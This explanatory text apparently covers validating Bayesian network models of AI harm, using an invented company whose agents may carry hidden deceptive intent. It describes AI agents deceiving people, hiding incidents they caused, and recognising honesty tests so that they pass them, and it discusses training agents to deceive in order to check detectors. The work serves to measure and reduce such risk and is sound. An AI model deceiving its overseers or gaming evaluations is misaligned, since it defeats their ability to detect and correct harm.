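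This mild conflict may come from an unusual state of the hidden variable rather than a wrong structure. The mixed result raises the probability of deceptive intent from 2% to 6.4%. If we count deceptive intent as another finding, the measure becomes negative, so deceptive intent would explain the conflict. The network predicts mixed results for 995 of the 10,000 agents, so one such agent is unremarkable, but 1,500 would be a reason to doubt the network. The measure is most useful for choosing which agents to investigate.

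The most familiar test is to withhold some incidents, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the withheld ones. This can't test the hidden part of the model if the model predicts only the number of incidents. If it also predicts which agents failed the honesty test, two structures can make different predictions. Suppose the experts are right that deceptive agents cause 40% of autonomous incidents. Then 35% of the agents in the withheld incidents should have failed the test, compared with 6.5% if intent has no effect. Ten withheld incidents would then favour the experts' structure by a factor of about 34 on average.

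The test's result can depend on how the company chooses which incidents to withhold. Earlier, 15 of the 50 autonomous incidents came from one customer's faulty setting, which also made its agents fail honesty tests. A random split would put some of these incidents in both halves, so a model that had mistaken the fault for deceptive intent would seem to predict well. Withholding all of a customer's incidents together avoids this, and withholding the most recent months shows whether the model still predicts well when the agents change.

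If a catastrophic harm has never happened, there are no incident data to withhold for testing. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that even where there are past losses, sources can differ greatly on how large they were.

### How many cases a missing arrow needs

Suppose half of the company's agents in each mode have internet access, and the experts drew no arrow from internet access to harm. If they were right, about half of the incidents should involve agents with access. If access doubles the harm rate, the share should be two-thirds. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the arrow, the number of incidents needed is roughly:

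n = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(s × (1 − s)))² / (s − 0.5)²

where s is the share of incidents that involve access.

| Effect of internet access on the harm rate | Incidents needed | Chance of detecting it with 60 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 950 | 10% |
| 1.5 times | 190 | 34% |
| 2 times | 68 | 74% |
| 3 times | 29 | 99% |

The company's 60 incidents can therefore reveal a large missing effect but not a moderate one. Effects of rare features are harder to detect. If only 2% of agents had internet access, detecting a doubling would take about 520 incidents. Testing whether access matters more in one mode than the other would rely on the company's 10 supervised incidents, and the effect would have to be about seven times as large in one mode as in the other to be detected. A modeller who checks 20 possible arrows at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

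Arrows between tests are easier to check because every agent provides data, not just those that cause harm. Detecting the excess agreement between C and D would take roughly 4,000 agents, and the company has 20,000. The company can therefore test how intent relates to its indicators much better than it can test how intent or anything else relates to harm. The test needs so many agents mostly because deceptive agents are rare. Williamson and colleagues could manage with 100 cases partly because every doctor in their network had some level of each ability.

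### When selective reporting looks like a missing arrow

A dependence in an incident dataset may come from how incidents got into it. Suppose half of 1,000 incidents happen at well-known companies, and 20% are severe at both well-known and other companies. Journalists cover every severe incident and every incident at a well-known company, but rarely cover minor incidents at other companies.

| Incident | Number | Capture probability | Entries |
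|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, well-known company | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Minor, well-known company | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Severe, other company | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Minor, other company | 400 | 1% | 4 |

In the dataset, 20% of incidents at well-known companies are severe, compared with 83% of incidents elsewhere. A test of independence would reject a diagram with no arrow between how well known a company is and how severe its incidents are, even though that diagram is correct. Both variables affect whether an incident enters the dataset, so studying only the recorded incidents creates a correlation between them.

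Selection doesn't always have this effect. Suppose fame and severity each multiplied the capture probability by five, raising it from 1% to 5% for incidents with either trait and to 25% for incidents with both. Then 56% of entries would be severe in both the famous and non-famous groups. The dataset would overstate the share of severe incidents but create no false dependence between fame and severity.

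Before adding an arrow, the modeller should therefore check whether the dependence also appears in data that include nearly every incident, such as a company's internal log. If no such data exist, the modeller should add the variable "in the dataset" to the network and test the network's predictions for recorded incidents only. A company's own decisions can create the same problem. If it withdraws every agent that fails both tests A and B, every remaining agent that failed A will have passed B, and the two tests will seem to measure opposite things.

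### Experiments that create the missing data

Experiments can sometimes show whether an arrow belongs in the network when incident records can't. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model against uplift studies, which measure how much access to an AI system helps people with a task. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the system, then compare how many succeed. Random assignment keeps common causes from distorting the comparison, such as skill that makes attackers more likely both to use AI and to succeed.

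Suppose 20% of novices can complete one step of an attack without AI, and the risk model predicts that 40% can with it. A trial with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the model predicts 30%, each group needs about 290 people. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with the model's estimates before adding the results to the model. Once the estimates include the results, the modeller can no longer use those results as an independent test of them.

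These studies test only one of the steps that lead to a loss, and volunteers in a controlled exercise aren't criminals facing defenders who adapt. A correct estimate for one step therefore doesn't validate the estimated yearly loss. However, Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary work, and recruited participants may be the only remaining way to establish a baseline.

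The company could run its own trial by randomly assigning jobs to supervised and autonomous agents. If autonomy causes the extra harm, the rates should stay near 0.001 for supervised agents and 0.005 for autonomous ones. About 3,000 deployments in each group would probably be enough to show that difference. If harder jobs explain all the extra harm, the two groups should have the same rate.

Nobody can assign deceptive intent to agents already in use, but researchers can train agents to have a known hidden disposition. Suppose the company trains 100 agents to deceive and gives them honesty tests, without telling the scorers which agents they are. If a test catches 80, its true detection rate for agents of this kind is probably between 71% and 87%. Tests C and D each catch half of the deceptive agents. About 25 of the 100 should fail both if deceptive intent is the only cause the two results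 share, and about 50 if half of the agents recognise both as tests and therefore pass them. The company could then detect the missing cause with 100 trained agents instead of 4,000 ordinary ones.

The objection is that trained deception may not resemble deception that arises by accident. Training might produce a crude habit that shows up everywhere, while an accidental disposition might appear only when lying is advantageous. If the test catches 80% of trained deceivers but only 40% of accidental ones, passing it lowers the probability of deceptive intent from 2% to 1.3%, rather than to the 0.4% that the 80% rate would imply.

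Agents that researchers deliberately trained to deceive may differ from agents that became deceptive without such training, but this matters less when a test does badly. If a test misses most of the deliberately trained agents, the company has little reason to trust it with others. If the test does well, the company could train more agents by quite different methods and check whether it catches a similar share of them. A similar share would make the result more credible, though natural deception could still differ from every trained kind.

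### Networks built entirely from judgment

Some networks have no data for any variable. Their builders usually ask the experts who supplied the structure whether it looks right. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, consider this check necessary but not sufficient. They propose assessing such networks against seven kinds of validity, adapted mostly from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe.

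| Kind of validity | Question to ask | Possible check for a network of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the model fit into existing research? | Relate it to work on deception, accidents and security |
| Face | Does it look right to experts? | Ask experts who didn't build it |
| Content | Does it contain all the relevant factors and states, and no others? | Look for omitted causes, such as evaluation awareness |
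| Concurrent | Do its parts behave like the same parts of related models? | Compare its phishing steps with those in another cyber model |
| Convergent | Does it resemble models of similar systems? | Compare it with a model of employee fraud |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of different systems? | See whether it would describe ordinary software faults equally well |
| Predictive | Does it behave as the real system would? | Set variables to extreme values |

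Pitchforth and Mengersen call face validity the weakest of their seven types of validity, because experts seldom disagree with their own judgment. They suggest dividing the experts into one group that builds the network and another that reviews it. The reviewers should assess the structure, the states and the probabilities separately, so that a plausible diagram doesn't distract them from implausible numbers. Reviewers can also try to pick out the one version of the network that matches the experts' answers from among several. If they can't, the details that distinguish it may have little support.

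Setting variables to extreme values can expose errors without any data. In the airport network, if no passengers arrive, the probability that officials process none should be 1. In the company's network, if agents have no access to tools or customers, the probability of harm should fall to nearly zero, even for agents with deceptive intent. If it stays at 0.10, the experts have left out the means by which agents cause harm.

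Eulig and colleagues object that this framework gives no numerical measure and that many of its questions require comparable models, which may not exist. Pitchforth and Mengersen accept that often no single test is conclusive and that confidence has to come from the weight of evidence. For AI harm, much of that evidence would come from comparing networks whose builders read the same papers and consulted the same few experts. Two such networks could match because they share a mistake, so a reviewer should find out where each structure came from before counting the match as evidence.

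## How much the result depends on the chosen structure

Two structures can fit all of a company's data equally well and still lead to different recommendations. The invented company's experts believe that deceptive agents cause 20 of the 50 incidents per 10,000 autonomous deployments, so they propose screening. Every agent would take the honesty test, which catches 80% of deceptive agents and flags 5% of the others, and the company would replace each agent that fails with one that passes. In the experts' network, this cuts the share of agents with deceptive intent from 2% to 0.4% and prevents about 15 of the 50 incidents. The company can check how much that estimate depends on the network's probabilities and how much it depends on the arrows.

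### Changing a probability

In a one-way sensitivity analysis, the modeller varies one probability and traces the effect on an output. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) notes that any joint probability is a linear function of any single entry in the tables. For a probability given some evidence, the function is one linear function divided by another, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) explains. If h is the harm rate for deceptive autonomous agents:

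P(deceptive intent | incident) = 0.02h / (0.02h + 0.003)

The 0.003 comes from the other agents (0.98 × 0.00306). The result is 40% at the experts' value of h = 0.10 and 57% at h = 0.20. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) defines the sensitivity value as the slope of the curve at the current value. The slope here is 2.4, so raising h by 0.01 raises the probability by about 2.4 percentage points.

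This calculation lets the overall incident rate rise with h. If the modeller keeps that rate at the recorded 0.005 by lowering the rate for honest agents, the slope is 4. Keeping the rate fixed in this way (expectation preservation) also means that the predicted number of incidents doesn't depend on h, so a sensitivity analysis of that number would show no effect. The company should instead analyse the number of incidents that screening prevents, because its decision depends on that number. The table shows how it responds to changes in one entry at a time, with the overall rate kept at its recorded value.

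| Probability | Experts' figure | Range tried | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for deceptive intent | 2% | 1% to 4% | 8 to 31 |
| Harm rate with deceptive intent | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 7 to 31 |
| Deceptive agents the test catches | 80% | 40% to 95% | 7 to 18 |
| Honest agents the test flags | 5% | 2.5% to 10% | 15 throughout |

The false-alarm rate affects only the number of agents the company has to replace, which rises from about 400 to 1,140 across that range.

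Varying one entry at a time can mislead when the experts' errors are related. Doubling the prior doubles the benefit and halving the harm rate halves it, but doing both leaves it at about 15, because the benefit depends mainly on the number of incidents deceptive agents cause, which is the prior times the harm rate. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) describes n-way analysis, which varies several entries together and would show that the two changes offset each other.

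### Changing an arrow

Every figure in the table depends on the assumption that deceptive intent causes harm. To test that assumption, the modeller draws other structures that the experts can't rule out, sets their probabilities to match the same records, and recalculates the benefit of screening.

Suppose 4% of autonomous jobs are hard. Half of the agents that get a hard job try to deceive someone, and 10% of hard jobs end in harm whether or not the agent deceives anyone. On other jobs, no agent deceives, and about 0.1% end in harm. This structure removes the arrow from intent to harm and adds arrows from job difficulty to both. Screening would then prevent no harm, because a replacement agent would get the same hard job, with the same 10% chance of harm.

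The modeller could also reverse the arrow so that it runs from harm to intent. Agents would then deceive people to hide an incident that had already happened, and a test before deployment would again prevent no harm.

| Structure | Agents with deceptive intent | Incidents per 10,000 | Incidents involving deceptive intent | Incidents that screening prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception causes harm | 2% | 50 | 20 | 15 |
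| Hard jobs cause both | 2% | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Agents deceive to hide harm | 2% | 50 | 20 | 0 |

Even if the company somehow learned which agents had deceptive intent in every deployment, those records would fit all three structures equally well. To tell the structures apart, the company would also need to know how hard each job was or when the intent arose.

Testing wider ranges of probabilities can reproduce some changes in structure, but not all of them. Removing an arrow has the same effect as giving deceptive and honest agents the same harm rate of 0.005. The range of 0.05 to 0.20 in the first table seemed generous, but it doesn't include that value. No change to the harm rates would reverse an arrow or add job difficulty.

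### Averaging the structures

Statisticians often combine rival models instead of choosing one. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, warn that analysts who pick a single model and proceed as if it were true become overconfident. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) gives each model a weight:

P(outcome | data) = sum over models of P(outcome | model, data) × P(model | data)

A model's weight, P(model | data), is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data.

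BMA has a good record in weather forecasting. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, applied it to five forecasts of the temperature two days ahead in the Pacific Northwest. The actual temperature fell between the lowest and highest forecasts only 29% of the time, rather than the two-thirds expected if the five had captured the real uncertainty. The researchers weighted each forecast by its performance over the previous 25 days and allowed for errors around each one. Their two-thirds intervals contained the actual temperature 66.9% of the time, and their 90% intervals contained it 90.0% of the time.

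Jackson and colleagues mistakenly cite this result in their workshop report as evidence that BMA gives narrower intervals than the raw forecasts. The two-thirds intervals were about twice as wide as the raw range, at 5.3 degrees against 2.5, which is why they contained the observed temperature more often. They were narrower only than intervals based on past weather, which were 17.2 degrees wide.

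The forecast with the third-smallest error got a weight of only 3% because it nearly duplicated two others that started from the same agency's data. Risk models built with advice from the same few experts should probably share a weight in the same way.

An average can also hide disagreement among forecasts. For one town, two of the corrected forecasts were about 12°C and the other three were 18 to 19°C. Their weighted average was about 15°C, which was not close to any of them, and the actual temperature was 19.5°C. The full BMA distribution had two peaks, and its 90% interval included the actual temperature.

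The company can't tell from its records which structure is right, whereas weather forecasters can check their forecasts within days. In one structure, deception causes harm; in the other, hard jobs cause both. If the two start with equal weights, the weights stay equal however many deployments the company logs, and the average benefit of screening is 7.6 incidents. If the first starts at 80% and the second at 20%, the average benefit is 12.2 incidents, and the difference comes entirely from the experts' opinions about the structures.

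When models don't fit equally well, their weights can still depend on arbitrary choices. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1. A prior with a standard deviation of 10 is almost flat over that range. Increasing the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the model's estimate but divides the model's weight by about 10.

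The weights can be misleading when every model is wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two models, one giving an event a probability of 20% and the other 80%. If the event is a fair coin landing heads, both are equally wrong. But if 100 tosses give 55 heads, BMA favours the 80% model by about a million to one. In roughly three out of four runs of 100 tosses, one of the models gets a weight above 99%, and which one depends on chance. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) finds the same polarisation among nearly equally wrong models in general, and uses it to explain why biologists' evolutionary trees are often assigned too much confidence. If all the company's structures omit the same cause of harm, BMA could therefore give almost all the weight to one of them.

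Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for such cases, which means weighting the models so that their mixture best predicts each recorded case from the rest. The weights are not treated as probabilities that a model is true. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking when a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect the true one among them. Stacking can't help the company choose between its structures, though, because every mixture of them predicts the records equally well.

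### Ranges and rankings

The company could avoid weights by reporting that screening prevents between 0 and 15 incidents. A range can also cover uncertain probabilities. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) describes credal networks, in which each variable has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. A range shows the disagreement, but a far-fetched structure can widen it as much as a plausible one, and the company may still not know what to do.

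Suppose the company can afford either screening or having people do the hard jobs, but not both. If hard jobs cause the harm, having people do them prevents 40 incidents, assuming they do the jobs safely. If deception causes the harm, this measure prevents only 2, because it removes only 4% of the jobs. Its range of 2 to 40 overlaps with the range for screening.

If all the structures ranked the two measures the same way, it would matter less that they give different numbers. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* points out that when every model recommends the same action, there is no need to combine them.

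Studies of epidemics have found that models can largely agree on which measures work best even when their case predictions differ widely. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, ran 37 published Ebola models on a population of 10,000. Without any intervention, the models predicted between 184 and 9,887 cases. Yet 29 of them ranked reducing transmission at funerals among the best two of five measures, and 33 ranked reducing transmission in the community among the best two.

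The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Seventeen of the models included neither hospitals nor funerals, so the researchers had to assume how much each measure would reduce transmission, using averages from eight more detailed models. All 17 ranked funerals first, and they make up most of the 22 models that did. Because they shared the same assumptions about each measure's effect, their agreement is closer to one result than to 17 independent ones. Six of the eight detailed models ranked reducing transmission in the community first.

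Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, collected 17 models of COVID-19 from 16 groups and compared four policies for reopening workplaces in a US county. The models generally produced the same ranking of the policies, but their predicted numbers of infections varied widely. Most individual models' predictions also had less than half the uncertainty of the equally weighted average. In 84 similar counties that stayed under restrictions, the median number of deaths was 48, against a predicted 73. This supports the prediction for one policy but doesn't test the ranking, because none of these counties reopened.

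Some of the disagreement arose only because groups interpreted the question differently. In the first round, they counted the days of closure from different starting dates, and their answers matched once the organisers clarified the question. Modellers of deceptive intent could disagree for the same reason.

### Several models with shared assumptions

Jackson and colleagues' report on their workshop with 22 experts describes an emerging consensus that AI risk needs several models. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold may want a cautious upper estimate, while a company choosing between safeguards may need only to know which works better. The other reason is that comparing models shows which assumptions the result depends on. The report suggests that agreement on the ranking of interventions may matter more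 for decisions than accurate totals.

Relying on a ranking that several models share is reasonable when the models differ in the assumptions that could change it. But ten teams whose networks all include an arrow from deceptive intent to harm would probably all recommend screening, even if their estimates of its benefit differed tenfold.

The report also warns that most current models treat their uncertain inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten inputs form 45. Touzet and colleagues likewise find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

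The choice of structure can change the result greatly. Suppose experts think an AI system has either a 20% or an 80% chance of succeeding at each of seven steps of an attack, and consider both equally likely. If the modeller draws each step's chance independently, the average probability of completing the attack is 0.8%. If the modeller instead assumes the system is either weak at every step or strong at every step, the average is 10.5%. Jackson and colleagues think the second assumption is more realistic, because AI capabilities tend to improve together. But modelling this dependence requires more uncertain numbers, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

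### Stable outputs can be wrong

Because there are no catastrophe outcomes to check a model against, participants proposed judging it partly by its internal behaviour. If changing an input barely changes the output, errors in that input may matter less. They also suggested using Shapley values to check whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts provide the estimates.

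Shapley values divide a change in the output among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the modeller could change them. Suppose a more cautious panel gives a prior of 1% and a harm rate of 0.05, so that screening prevents 3.6 incidents instead of 15.2. Raising the prior to the original 2% prevents another 3.6 incidents if the modeller changes it first and another 7.7 if the harm rate changes first, so the prior's Shapley value is about 5.7. The harm rate accounts for the remaining 6 or so.

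Every panel might find that these two inputs matter about equally and that the false-alarm rate hardly matters. The ranking would then be stable, but if hard jobs cause the harm, the true benefit of screening would still be zero. Jackson and colleagues accept that stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. Stability shows that a conclusion can hold despite errors in the experts' numbers, provided the structure is right. Using it as a general quality score would also reward modellers for leaving out the variables they are least sure about.

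Another workshop proposal is to record each assumption, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are in it. The company's record might look like this invented example.

| Assumption | Evidence | Reason to review it | Effect on screening if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of agents have deceptive intent | Expert judgment | The company adopts a new model | Prevents 8 incidents if the share is 1% |
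| The test catches 80% of them | Trials on agents trained to deceive | Agents start to recognise the test | Prevents 7 if it catches 40% |
| Deceptive intent causes harm | Expert judgment | Agents behind incidents pass the test as often as others | Prevents none |
| The log is complete | Spot checks | Customers report incidents missing from it | Prevents 30 if half of all incidents are missing |

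Participants generally agreed that such events should trigger updates, because a fixed schedule may be too slow when AI changes quickly and wasteful when it doesn't. They didn't agree on how often to update, and they left open which type of model suits which risk, how to combine models that disagree, and what standard of validation is enough when the outcome has never happened. They also didn't settle who should maintain the models, though some wanted developers to build the basic ones and outside evaluators to challenge them.

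### Choosing the next measurement

Value-of-information analysis calculates how much a measurement would improve a decision. Li and colleagues use this formula for the value of learning which model is right:

value = average of the best result under each model − best average result from a single choice

The table applies it to the company's choice between two measures, giving each structure a weight of 50%.

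| Incidents prevented | Deception causes harm | Hard jobs cause both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen agents | 15.2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Have people do the hard jobs | 2 | 40 | 21 |
| Choose after learning the structure | 15.2 | 40 | 27.6 |

Without more information, the company should have people do the hard jobs. Learning the structure first would prevent another 6.6 incidents on average (27.6 − 21). At $20,000 per incident, learning the structure would be worth up to about $132,000.

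By contrast, learning the exact harm rate for deceptive agents has no value here because it could not change the choice, although the rate was among the most influential entries in the sensitivity analysis. Even at 0.25, the highest value consistent with the log, screening would prevent an average of 19.7 incidents across the two structures, which is below 21.

A better measurement would be to give the honesty test to restored pre-deployment copies of the agents behind the 50 incidents. If deception causes harm, about 35% should fail. If hard jobs cause both deception and harm, the agents had no deceptive intent before deployment, and only about 5% should fail. Testing just 10 of the 50 is worth 4.7 incidents, and testing all of them is worth nearly the full 6.6. These values depend on the starting weights, but learning the structure is worth at least two incidents if the deception structure's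 starting weight is anywhere between 15% and 95%.

In the Ebola study, Li and colleagues calculated that learning which model was right would reduce cases by 11%. Learning only which type of structure was right would provide 82% of that benefit, while learning how large the outbreak would be would provide 12%, although public debate had focused mostly on size.

The calculation covers only the listed structures. Suppose neither is right, and 15 of the 50 incidents come from the customer whose faulty setting makes agents fail honesty tests. If the restored agents keep that setting, about 17 of the 50 would fail the tests, almost exactly what the deception structure predicts. The company would then pay for screening, but the replacement agents would get the same faulty setting. Before acting on the result, the company should check whether most of the failures come from one customer.
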